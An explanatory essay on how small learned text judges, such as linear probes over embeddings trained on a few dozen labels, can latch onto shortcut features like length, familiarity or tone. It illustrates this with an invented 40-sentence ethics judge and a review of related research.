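# Shortcut features in text judges trained on a few dozen examples

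## What a learned judge is and how it can be right for the wrong reason

A learned judge is a model trained to score texts using examples that people have labelled. Search researchers train judges to decide whether a document answers a query, and AI developers train them to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The labels stand in for the target property, a quality that the builder can recognise but cannot write down as a rule. For a judge of ethical writing, the target property might be sound ethical reasoning.

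A judge can score its training examples correctly without learning the quality they were meant to teach. If the approved sentences happen to be the short ones, it can do nearly as well by using length as by using meaning. Such a judge would score a simple, familiar sentence above one that gives an ethical reason, and with only a few dozen examples its builder might never notice. Nobody seems to have published a study of exactly this case. The closest evidence comes from small classifiers on other tasks and from reward models, which are judges that usually learn from thousands of comparisons or more and whose scores are then used to train another model.

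### From a text to a score

Most small judges start from a pretrained language model, which turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of numbers for each token based on its context, and pools those lists into one, often by averaging. Pooling can lose information, and *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) attempts to trace which linguistic properties survive it. The final list is still long. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, Qu (2026) tested small-data classifiers on three embedding models, which represent a text with 384, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers.

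The simplest way to get a score out of an embedding is a linear probe, a weighted sum of its coordinates:

$$s(x) = w_1 e_1(x) + w_2 e_2(x) + \dots + w_d e_d(x) + b$$

Here $e_i(x)$ is the $i$-th number in the embedding of text $x$. Training chooses the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ so that approved examples score above zero and rejected ones below. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability of approval, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts the weights to make the training labels as probable as possible, normally with a penalty on large weights. The language model's own weights do not change. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), for example, the probe takes the 768 numbers that the language model BERT computes for a token in a story and sorts it into one of five categories, such as time or causality. A probe can only use information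 already in the embedding, and training can use any coordinate that helps to separate approved examples from rejected ones, whatever that coordinate encodes.

The numbers can come from a language model's internal activations instead of a sentence embedding. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, prompted a model to evaluate a reply and fitted the probe to the model's activations at the point where the rating would come next. One advantage is that a probe gives the same reply the same score every time. When they asked models for the same rating ten times, even the most consistent ones gave their most common answer in only 70–80% of runs.

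Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The method in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is typical. It replaces the last component of a pretrained model, which produces probabilities for some 50,000 possible next words, with one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts the model to give higher numbers to the replies people preferred. LoRA, a variant that takes less computation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to build a separate judge for each search topic from 64 to 256 documents labelled by a single human assessor. They deliberately overfitted each judge to that assessor, since it only had to reproduce one person's idea of relevance on one topic. With 128 labels per topic, the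 judges were already more reliable than the prompted language models they tested. So a judge trained on little data can still be useful, at least when its task is this narrow.

Prompting an existing language model to act as a judge does not change its parameters. The builder writes instructions, perhaps adds a few labelled examples, and asks the model to grade a new text. *UDHRBench* (2026) prompted judges this way to decide whether answers were in line with human rights, and gave them four examples in one setting.

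Qu compared all these approaches. With two or three labels per class, prompting beat both fine-tuning methods by a wide margin on the two datasets where Qu tried it. By ten labels per class, at least one fine-tuned model had caught up on each dataset. The linear probe took well under a tenth of a second to fit and apply on a task where prompting took about 49 seconds, which is a decent reason to use a probe.

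### Why anyone trains on forty examples

Careful labels are slow and expensive to collect. An expert oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some tasks take several hours. Ethical judgements may cost less to label, but a builder still has to find careful readers and handle their disagreements. Forty labels is low even for work with little data. *JudgePanel* (2026), a method for adapting judges to new domains, describes 200 to 500 human labels as a "small set".

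When labels are this scarce, builders may be tempted to train on all of them and report training accuracy, the share of the training examples that the judge labels correctly. Held-out accuracy is the share it labels correctly among examples kept out of training. Measuring it leaves fewer labels for training, but some builders do it anyway. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) drew the examples for its prompted judge from a fifth of its 97 human-rated stories and kept the rest for checking. Held-out results from tiny training sets vary a lot. With five examples per class and the smallest embeddings, Qu's linear probe labelled 80% of test items correctly when sorting banking queries into 77 kinds, but only 47% when sorting questions into six types.

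Held-out accuracy is the better guide, but only to texts like the ones held out. If the good sentences are shorter throughout the collection, they are also shorter in the held-out part, so a judge that relies on length can still score well there.

### Shortcut features

A surface feature is a property of the wording that a program can measure without understanding the text, such as length, word frequency or punctuation. Many surface features are harmless because they are unrelated to the labels. A shortcut feature is one that predicts the labels in the available data, is not the target property, and fails on texts that have one without the other. A shortcut need not be a surface feature. For example, a pleasant tone can be a shortcut, even though detecting it takes some understanding of meaning.

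Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a statistical definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides, and during deployment it adds none. This definition can miss a shortcut. If ethical soundness alone determined every label in a training set, length could add no information, so it would not count as spurious however heavily the judge relied on it. The looser definition above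 covers that case.

Li and colleagues also propose a way to put a number on the problem, and it is easy to follow with length and soundness as the two features. Collect pairs of texts that differ in length and match in soundness. For each pair, write 1 if the judge gives both texts the same label and 0 if it does not, subtract the same quantity for the true labels, and average the results to get $S_{\text{length}}$. Do the same for pairs that match in length and differ in soundness to get $S_{\text{sound}}$. The shortcut bias is

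$$\frac{S_{\text{sound}} - S_{\text{length}}}{2}$$

A judge that uses only length splits every pair it should keep together and joins every pair it should split, so $S_{\text{length}} = -1$, $S_{\text{sound}} = +1$ and the bias is 1. A judge that makes no mistakes on these pairs has a bias of 0.

The standard precedent is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans was responding to head jerks and shifts of the body rather than doing arithmetic. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts that people gave these cues without being aware of it. Similar cases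 occur in machine learning. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues classified recordings of speakers with and without Alzheimer's disease at nearly 100% accuracy from the silent stretches alone.

### Forty invented sentences

In an invented example, a builder labels 40 sentences to train a judge of ethical reasoning, approving 20 and rejecting 20. The approved sentences are mostly short and plain, like "I helped my neighbour carry her bags". The rejected ones are mostly long rationalisations. One of the shortest, at 11 words, is "Since nobody would trace the missing money, taking it seemed reasonable". Eighteen of the approved sentences have fewer than 12 words, compared with three of the rejected ones.

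The builder fits a linear probe to the embeddings, and the probe labels all 40 sentences correctly. Perfect accuracy is weak evidence of a good judge when there are so few labels and so many coordinates. The shortcut bias over these sentences is also zero, but only because the judge makes no errors on them.

Then the builder tries two new sentences, "Everyone had a nice day" and "I broke my promise to meet him because an injured cyclist needed help, and I told him why". The judge gives the first a higher score.

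That is backwards if the target property is sound ethical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes moral reasoning as responsible thinking about what one ought to do, guided by an assessment of the reasons. The cyclist sentence reports a decision of that sort, and it closely resembles a case in Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930), in which someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could help the victims of an accident by breaking the promise. Ross says that the promise creates one duty and the victims' distress another, and that the right act is whichever is "more of a duty" in the circumstances. He calls these prima facie duties, meaning that each would settle the matter if no other duty competed with it. The words "and I told him why" also matter, because someone who breaks an outweighed promise still owes the other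 person something. In a similar case in 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023), someone who misses lunch with a friend to drive an injured mother to hospital owes the friend an apology.

Some philosophers would not accept Ross's account. According to Ross, G. E. Moore would justify the broken promise by the greater good it produces, while Kant would not allow breaking a promise to relieve distress. A strict Kantian might therefore reject the decision, but would still find a duty, a competing need and a stated reason in the sentence. "Everyone had a nice day" reports no decision, so it contains no ethical reasoning for a judge to reward.

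The builder's labels have their own problem. The missing-money sentence is also shaped like an argument, with "since" in place of the cyclist sentence's "because", but it gives only a reason to expect not to be caught, which has no bearing on whether taking the money is right. So the shape of an argument appears mainly in the rejected pile. The approved pile barely shows the target property. Carrying a neighbour's bags is kind, but that example involves no weighing of one consideration against another.

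### Length, familiarity and tone

At least three features could have produced the wrong ranking. The simplest is length. "Everyone had a nice day" has 5 words and the cyclist sentence has 18, so they fall on opposite sides of the length that roughly divides the training data. Embeddings can carry this information. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), which decodes sentences from brain recordings, checked candidate embeddings for a correlation between sentence length and the main directions of variation, out of concern that length would compete with meaning as a shortcut. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) studied whether embeddings reflect how many propositions a sentence contains. A simple token count correlated at 0.81 with the reference annotation, higher than two of the three probes. But the probes were not just measuring length, because between sentences of equal length they still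 picked the right one 67–71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Familiarity is how common a text's words and phrasing are, measured by word frequency or by the probability that a language model gives the text. Familiarity and shortness often occur together, but "Magnanimity suits my aunt" is short and odd, while a child's account of a trip to the park can run to forty words without an unusual one. There is indirect evidence that a probe can decode a lot from vocabulary alone. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) re-examined properties that other researchers had decoded from language models, from the locations of cities to emotions and pain, and found that much of the same decoding worked with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. That result concerns word associations rather than word frequency, and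 none of the probes judged ethics, so it shows only that a familiarity shortcut is plausible.

Of the three, tone is the best documented as something a probe can read. In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, Moghadasi (2026) fitted linear probes to eleven embedding models released between 2021 and 2026 and recovered whether a sentence was positive or negative with up to 91.3% accuracy. The direction that separates positive from negative accounted for only about 2–7% of the variation in the embeddings of the four models for which Moghadasi gives the figure, but a probe can put a large weight on a small signal. Those probes had 4,000 training sentences, and ordinary ones needed 50 to 100 labels per class to reach their best accuracy, so a builder with 20 per class would get a less accurate reading of tone. But on hate speech and offensiveness, a probe on one of the 2026 models did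 about as well as always guessing the more common label. Moghadasi did not test anything like ethical soundness, but if it is as hard to detect as hate speech, a probe could easily detect the tone of the builder's sentences and barely detect their soundness.

In the builder's data the three features are confounded, which means they vary together, so the labels cannot show which one matters. The approved sentences are mostly short, ordinary and pleasant. The judge cannot be using length alone, since a cutoff at 12 words sorts only 35 of the 40 correctly and the judge got all 40 right. But "Everyone had a nice day" is shorter, more familiar and more pleasant than the cyclist sentence, which contains "broke" and "injured". The builder can tell from the bad ranking that something is wrong with the judge, but cannot rule out any of the three features.

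## Why forty examples do not fix what a judge learns

Forty labels rule out few possible judges. Many different sets of weights sort the builder's sentences perfectly, some by length, some by tone and perhaps some by soundness, and the training method selects one of them for reasons unrelated to ethics. Arithmetic gives a fair estimate of how loosely the labels constrain the weights and which solutions the training method tends to produce.

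### Any forty labels will fit

If the embedding has 768 numbers, as BERT's does, the probe has 769 numbers to adjust, counting the offset. Requiring a score of exactly +1 for each approved sentence and −1 for each rejected one gives 40 linear equations, and 40 equations in 769 unknowns have a solution unless the embeddings are related in some special way. This is true whatever the labels mean, so even if the builder had labelled each sentence by tossing a coin, some probe would still have matched all 40 labels.

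Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted exactly how many labellings a linear classifier can fit, a result better known from a journal article of the following year. It applies to points in general position, which rules out accidental alignments such as three points of a plane lying on one line. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier with an offset can fit

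$$L(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

of the $2^n$ possible labellings. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof, which adds the points one at a time. Take a labelling of the old points that some boundary separates. If such a boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so $L(n+1,d) = L(n,d) + L(n,d-1)$, and repeating this step gives the formula.

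With two labels, A and B, three points in a plane have 8 possible labellings, and a straight line can produce all of them. Four points have 16, and a line can produce 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, a line cannot produce the two labellings in which one pair of opposite corners is A and the other pair is B.

When $n$ is at most $d+1$, the sum covers every labelling. A probe on 768 numbers can therefore fit any of the roughly 1.1 trillion labellings of forty sentences. The share of labellings it can fit drops to half only at 1,538 sentences. With an embedding of just ten numbers, a probe could fit about one in 600 labellings of the forty sentences, so perfect training accuracy would be good evidence that the labels track something in the embedding, though that could still be length.

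Real data are rarely in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's theorem to data that occupy only a small part of the space, and find that a classifier's capacity then depends on how many dimensions the data span rather than on how many coordinates they have. This matters less with only forty examples, because their embeddings only need to span 39 dimensions for every labelling to fit. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) analysed a large collection of comments and found that the ten strongest directions accounted for only 21–23% of the variation in two sentence-embedding models, so the comments were spread over far more than ten dimensions. The most likely exception is a pair of nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, because separating them takes very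 large weights, which a penalty on large weights may prevent.

Cover also called a new point ambiguous if two classifiers both fit the training set perfectly but disagree about it. With 40 sentences in 768 dimensions, every new sentence in general position is ambiguous. So two probes can both get all 40 right while one approves "Everyone had a nice day" and the other rejects it. Adding examples reduces ambiguity slowly. For random labellings in many dimensions, a new point is almost certain to be ambiguous until there are two examples per dimension, and with ten per dimension (7,680 sentences here) about one new point in nine is still ambiguous.

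Cover deliberately left out two things that help in practice. Examples of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. So the theorem implies only that the labels don't determine the boundary, not that a probe will learn a bad one.

### Coincidences in a small sample

A feature unrelated to the labels will still correlate with them slightly by chance. Over many samples of $n$ examples, this correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For 40 examples the standard deviation is 0.16, so a single irrelevant feature seldom looks important.

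But sentences have many features. Among 100 independent, irrelevant features, the largest correlation with the labels, ignoring sign, is above 0.4 about two times in three. Among 768, it is typically about 0.5. The coordinates of an embedding are not independent of each other, so they offer fewer chances for a coincidence than the same number of independent features would. However, a probe can combine many weak coincidences, which is how it can fit labels assigned by coin toss.

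If 14 of the 20 approved sentences contained a comma and six of the 20 rejected ones did, the correlation between commas and approval would be 0.4, and a rule based on commas would sort 28 of the 40 sentences correctly. That can look like a discovery, and a builder could probably think of a reason why commas go with careful thought.

Whether a sentence has fewer than 12 words correlates with its label at 0.75, nearly five standard deviations from zero. Chance is not a believable explanation, and the pattern more likely comes from how the builder came up with sentences, because a small kindness is quick to describe while a rationalisation takes a subordinate clause or two.

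### How training picks one probe

Logistic regression does not pick at random among the probes that fit. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse which one it picks. Let $y_i$ be +1 for an approved sentence and −1 for a rejected one, and shift the embeddings $x_i$ so that they average zero. As the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the direction of the fitted weights approaches the solution of

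$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

This is the maximum-margin classifier. The constraint only excludes probes that make mistakes, because scaling up the weights of any error-free probe eventually brings every score past 1. Among the remaining probes, the one with the smallest weights leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Gradient descent with no penalty also moves the weights toward the same direction.

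The next step is to describe the embeddings by their principal directions. The sentences vary most along the first of these, next most along the second, and so on, with variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$. Let $v_k$ be the weight the probe would put on direction $k$ if every direction had first been rescaled to a variance of 1. It measures how much the probe relies on that direction. The actual weight is $v_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so the quantity that training minimises becomes

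$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A small weight on a direction with large variance is enough to move the score. Relying equally on a direction with a twenty-fifth of the variance takes a weight five times as large, which adds 25 times as much to the sum of squared weights. An ordinary penalty of fixed strength also favors directions with large variance, because it adds a multiple of this sum to the training error.

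A case with two features makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose a shortcut measures 5 for every approved sentence and −5 for every rejected one, while the target property measures 1 and −1. Both predict the labels perfectly. With weights $w_s$ and $w_t$, every sentence gives the same constraint, $5w_s + w_t \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy it lie along the direction (5, 1), which gives

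$$(w_s, w_t) = \tfrac{1}{26}(5, 1)$$

The shortcut then supplies 25/26 (96%) of each training score, and the target property supplies the rest. The table compares this probe with two others that also label every training sentence correctly. Among the new sentences, "Everyone had a nice day" is assumed to have the shortcut but not the target property, and the cyclist sentence is assumed to have the target property but not the shortcut.

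| Probe | Squared size of the weights | Score for "Everyone had a nice day" | Score for the cyclist sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target property only, weights (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Shortcut only, weights (0.2, 0) | 0.04 | +1 | −1 |
| Smallest weights, (5, 1)/26 | 0.038 | +0.92 | −0.92 |

The probe the builder wants has 26 times the squared size of the one training selects. The selected probe gives wrong answers with almost as much confidence as right ones, so the score doesn't show which answers are wrong.

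If both features are rescaled to the same size, the smallest weights become (1/2, 1/2) and the shortcut's share falls to 50%. This is an improvement, but the judge still doesn't measure soundness, since it scores both new sentences zero. The features are still perfectly confounded, and rescaling adds no information about which one matters.

A judge can learn which feature is the target only from examples where the target and the shortcut disagree. Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which rescales the principal directions to equal variance before fitting the probe. They derive a formula for the result in an artificial dataset with one target feature, one shortcut and many coordinates of noise. If the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time, the formula gives the target feature about 98% of the two features' combined contribution, however large the shortcut is. As the match rate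 approaches 100%, the target feature's share falls toward 50%.

The builder's cutoff at 12 words matches 35 of the 40 labels. That is close to 90%, but it is less encouraging than it sounds because the formula holds for very large samples and the builder has only five exceptions. In Holstege and colleagues' simulation without whitening, logistic regression relied on the shortcut for most of 1,000 training points and used the noise coordinates to fit the exceptions. A probe with 768 coordinates can easily do the same for five sentences. Whitening also requires estimating how the embeddings vary in every direction, and 40 sentences are too few to do this precisely. It brought no significant gain on the one text benchmark Holstege and colleagues tried.

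Fine-tuned judges may have the same bias toward shortcuts. Li and colleagues prove that a simplified neural network learns features with higher explained variance earlier in training, which favours shortcuts. In their model, computing each update from all the examples favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favours the target feature. Using all the examples in every update is tempting when there are only 40. I would not rely on this result much, because the proof assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. The result also has little relevance to a probe with a fixed penalty, which ends up with the same weights whatever the batch size.

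### How large the suspected shortcuts are

We should expect trouble only if the shortcut accounts for more of the variation in the embedding than the target property does. Directions with large variation are often useful, as Holstege and colleagues acknowledge, and probes can work with few labels partly because they favor those directions. The risk therefore depends on how much of the variation in text embeddings comes from length, word frequency and tone.

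Researchers have known for a decade that embeddings encode text length. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), classifiers recovered the approximate length of a sentence from the embeddings of one kind of neural network with 82–87% accuracy, against a baseline of 20%. Even plain averages of word vectors gave 45–65%, although averaging should remove information about the number of words. *SPARTA* (2025) found that, across 790 texts, one of the 768 numbers in each embedding from SONAR, a newer model, had a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens. For randomly chosen numbers in the embedding, the average correlation was 0.20, ignoring sign.

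*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* comes closer to measuring how large a direction length is. It cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so that only length varied. In BGE, one of the sentence-embedding models, a measure of how alike the embeddings were rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the texts grew longer. Longer comments also had embeddings closer to the average direction of the whole collection, with a correlation of 0.60 between closeness and the logarithm of length. This is good evidence that length moves embeddings along a shared direction. But the builder's sentences probably cover a much narrower range than 10 to 150 words, which would make length a smaller direction in the builder's data.

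In contrast, *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong correlation between length and any coordinate or principal component in the embeddings of 4,410 examples. The correlations of individual coordinates with relative length were scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A probe might still be able to use length, because a weighted sum can combine weak signals from hundreds of coordinates. But the result suggests that length is not a large direction in every embedding model.

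The evidence for word frequency is strong, but it concerns single words. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) found that the two directions of greatest variation among word vectors encode how common a word is. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022) found the same association, and signs of frequency remained even in vectors trained on shuffled text, where nothing but frequency could explain them. In both papers, each word has one fixed vector. Averaging these vectors would preserve the typical frequency of a sentence's words, but modern sentence embeddings come from models that process words in context, and we can only guess whether frequency is still a leading direction in them.

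Tone could plausibly be among the largest directions in a sentence embedding. Moghadasi attributed 2–7% of variation to tone, while the strongest direction in each of the two sentence-embedding models above accounted for only 3–4%. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ.

None of these studies measured how much variance comes from the soundness of an ethical argument, so it is a hypothesis that the suspected shortcuts account for more variance than soundness does. I think it is likely for the builder's data, where very few of the approved sentences contain any reasoning and soundness has little chance to vary independently.

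### Eight correct out of eight

The natural check is to test the judge on sentences held back from training. Suppose the builder trains on 32 sentences and the judge labels the other eight correctly. A judge with a true accuracy of 63% would label all eight correctly 2.5% of the time, so 63% is the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. Raising the lower end to 90% would take about 35 held-out sentences, all labeled correctly, and the builder has only forty in total.

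Trying several versions weakens the result still further. A judge with a true accuracy of 70% gets all eight sentences right about 6% of the time. If the builder tries ten such judges with different settings, and their errors are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one looks perfect. Variants of one probe make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower, but a builder who reports only the best run still overstates what the eight sentences show.

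Cross-validation makes better use of scarce labels. The builder splits the 40 sentences into five groups, trains five judges, each with a different group left out, and tests each judge on the group it did not see, so every sentence is tested once. If all 40 answers are right, treating them as independent gives a lower bound on accuracy of 91%. This bound is somewhat optimistic because the five judges share most of their training data.

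But the bound only applies to new sentences produced the same way as the builder's, and every group in the cross-validation has the same confound. A judge that uses only the 12-word cutoff would get 35 of the 40 sentences right. If the builder tests it on eight of them drawn at random, there is a 31% chance that the eight include none of the five exceptions, in which case the judge scores 100%.

Only the five exceptions distinguish this length cutoff from soundness: two long sentences that were approved and three short ones that were rejected. The cutoff gets all five wrong. If a judge gets all five right when they are held out, the 95% lower bound on its accuracy for such sentences is still only 48%, so it could still be doing no better than a coin toss.

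### What more labels would fix

Collecting more sentences in the same way would fix the coincidental shortcuts but not the length shortcut. Going from 40 labels to 4,000 cuts the standard deviation of a chance correlation from 0.16 to 0.016, and the accidental comma rule disappears.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain why with a simple model of how people write examples. Start with a task in which short sentences are as likely to be sound as unsound. Whenever a short, unsound sentence comes to mind, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. Among the short sentences that survive, there are $1-r$ unsound ones for every sound one, so the share of sound ones is

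$$p = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The formula does not include the number of examples, so a larger collection only brings the observed share closer to $p$. In the builder's data, 18 of the 21 short sentences are approved, which is the share the model gives when $r$ is 5/6. It is as though the builder had passed over five of every six short bad sentences, probably without noticing. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough description of the outcome, not as a psychological account of how people write.

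They also turn the model into a test. For a feature that occurs in $n$ examples, of which a share $\hat p$ are approved, they calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat p - \tfrac12}{\sqrt{1/(4n)}}$$

The short sentences give $z = 3.3$, well above the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level when testing a single feature. The test would miss a milder bias. If 14 of the 21 short sentences had been approved, $z$ would be 1.5, too low to give the builder statistical grounds for concern, even if a habit of discarding half of the short bad sentences had caused the imbalance. A small collection therefore produces coincidences and hides moderate biases among them.

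Mild biases affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Many single words were significantly associated with a label, even "for" and "to". They then gave a fine-tuned model single-word inputs. The model's probability for the associated label averaged 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly associated words than for weakly associated ones. On RTE, a similar dataset, the gap was only about 2 points. Ordinary held-out tests miss this because their examples come from the same writers as the training examples.

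The paper's title refers to tasks where no single simple feature should carry any information about the label. The paper argues that understanding language means combining parts that carry little information individually, so the word "amazing" should not by itself settle whether a film review is positive. This standard is demanding, and a builder need not accept all of it. Giving a reason takes words, so sentences that contain sound reasoning may well be longer on average in ordinary writing. A judge that used length could then be right more often than not, which would be good enough for some purposes. The builder's judge would not benefit, because it learned to associate sound reasoning with shorter sentences.

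### Whether pretraining makes the target easy to find

The best objection to this pessimism is that the probe uses embeddings from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text about right and wrong. If pretraining has made ethical soundness a large direction in the embedding, the penalty that favours large directions will favour soundness, and a few dozen labels may be enough.

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) used part of the ETHICS dataset in which crowdworkers judged which of two situations was more pleasant. They embedded the situations with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and found the direction along which the embeddings varied most, which requires no labels. They used labels only afterward, to decide which end of the direction meant "more pleasant" and where to set the threshold. Using that direction alone, they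 identified the more pleasant situation 73.7% of the time. A BERT model fine-tuned on the entire training set had reached 74.6%.

The next year, the technical report *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) put the figure at 73.9% and reached 81.8% with 300 directions. BERT had needed thousands of labelled comparisons to learn this property, but it lay along the strongest direction of a newer embedding, where even a handful of labels might have been enough to find it.

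The crowdworkers judged pleasantness, which is a problem because tone alone gives the answer in many pairs. In one pair, a new toothbrush's bristles "felt soft" in one version and "hurt my gums" in the other. Any feature that separates nice words from nasty ones would get this right. Since Moghadasi's probes detected tone so easily in later embedding models, tone could plausibly account for much of the 73.9%.

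Tone might not account for everything. In another pair, the narrator eats either an apple or a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent, "since it looked tasty and sweet, but it was sour". The wording is otherwise identical, so a correct answer depends on something about apples and detergent. That could be knowledge that one of them is poisonous, or just the words that usually appear near "Tide pod". Freire and colleagues report accuracy over all pairs together, so their figures can't be used to separate these explanations. One test would be to score the pairs with a simple measure of tone and check how accurate the direction is on pairs where tone is tied or favors the wrong answer.

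The choice of texts also helped Freire and colleagues. The strongest direction in a set of embeddings depends on which texts were embedded, and they point out that their texts came from a dataset built to isolate the concept they were looking for. The builder's 40 sentences are short, pleasant remarks and long, evasive ones, so the strongest direction there is quite likely to be the difference between those two styles, which mixes length, familiarity and tone.

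Even if the 2023 result is exactly what it appears to be, it is a problem for this judge. A broken promise and an injured cyclist are less pleasant than a nice day, so a probe that measured pleasantness perfectly would still put the two sentences in the wrong order.

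## Experiments in which two features fit the same labels

To find out which of two features a judge relies on, researchers train it on examples where both features predict the same label, then test it on examples where they predict different ones. For instance, they could approve only short, sound sentences and reject only long, unsound ones. A judge could then label the whole training set correctly by either length or soundness. The test would use long, sound sentences and short, unsound ones, and each answer would show which feature the judge had used.

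Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, score the outcome as a simple share. Take $N$ test texts on which features $h_1$ and $h_2$ always disagree. The judge $f$ follows $h_1$ on a share

$$A(h_1) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h_1(x)]$$

of them and follows $h_2$ on the rest. If $h_1$ is soundness and $h_2$ is length, a judge that uses only length scores 0, and a judge with no preference scores about 0.5.

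A judge might ignore soundness simply because it can't detect it. To test for this, the experiment needs a control in which the same kind of judge is trained on each feature alone, with nothing else in the data that predicts the labels. The results show a preference between the two features only if the judge can learn both.

### Detecting a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, applied this design to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model of the same family as BERT. They paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 tasks, each with about 10,000 training sentences. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every negative sentence had neither. The main verb ends in "-ing" in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice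 purr". The test sentences came from different templates, so a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar sentence pattern.

The team fine-tuned the published RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, and twelve models they had pretrained themselves on between 1 million and 1 billion words. Most of the models passed the controls. When both features fitted the labels, only the published RoBERTa showed a fairly regular preference for the grammatical feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The other models favoured the surface feature overall, even though most of them could learn the grammatical one when only that feature fitted the labels. So showing that a probe can read ethical soundness from an embedding would not establish that the builder's judge uses it.

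The models strongly preferred title case to grammar, and they had a weaker preference for the presence of "the" and for word order. Most of them followed grammar over length, even when the training data gave them no reason to. This is mildly encouraging for the builder, but a verb's form is a much simpler property than the soundness of a reason, and Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining before they prefer higher-level features.

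They also replaced a small share of the training set with sentences where the surface feature predicted the wrong label. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to classifying by grammar when this share was between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words did so when it was between 0.3% and 1%. In one task, where the competing features were verb form and title case, ten such sentences in 10,000 were enough to make the published RoBERTa classify by verb form.

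Five of the builder's 40 sentences contradict the length cutoff. That is 12.5%, a much larger share than 1%, but 1% of 10,000 examples is 100. The experiment kept the size of the training set fixed, so it can't separate the effect of the share of contradicting examples from the effect of their number.

### Easy features, predictive features and the amount of data

Warstadt and colleagues' results don't explain why models favor title case over grammar but do not favor length over grammar. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a fine-tuned model will use a feature can be predicted from how easily a probe can extract the feature after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. They found that extractability helps predict when models rely on shortcuts.

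Two features that vary together will look equally easy to extract, so *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measures extractability with Lovering and colleagues' procedure, which varies one feature at a time. For the target feature, a probe separates texts that have only the shortcut from texts that have both features. For the shortcut, it separates texts that have only the shortcut from texts that have neither. The result is a description length, roughly the amount of information needed to record the labels for someone who already has the model's representations. It is short if the probe learns quickly and makes few mistakes.

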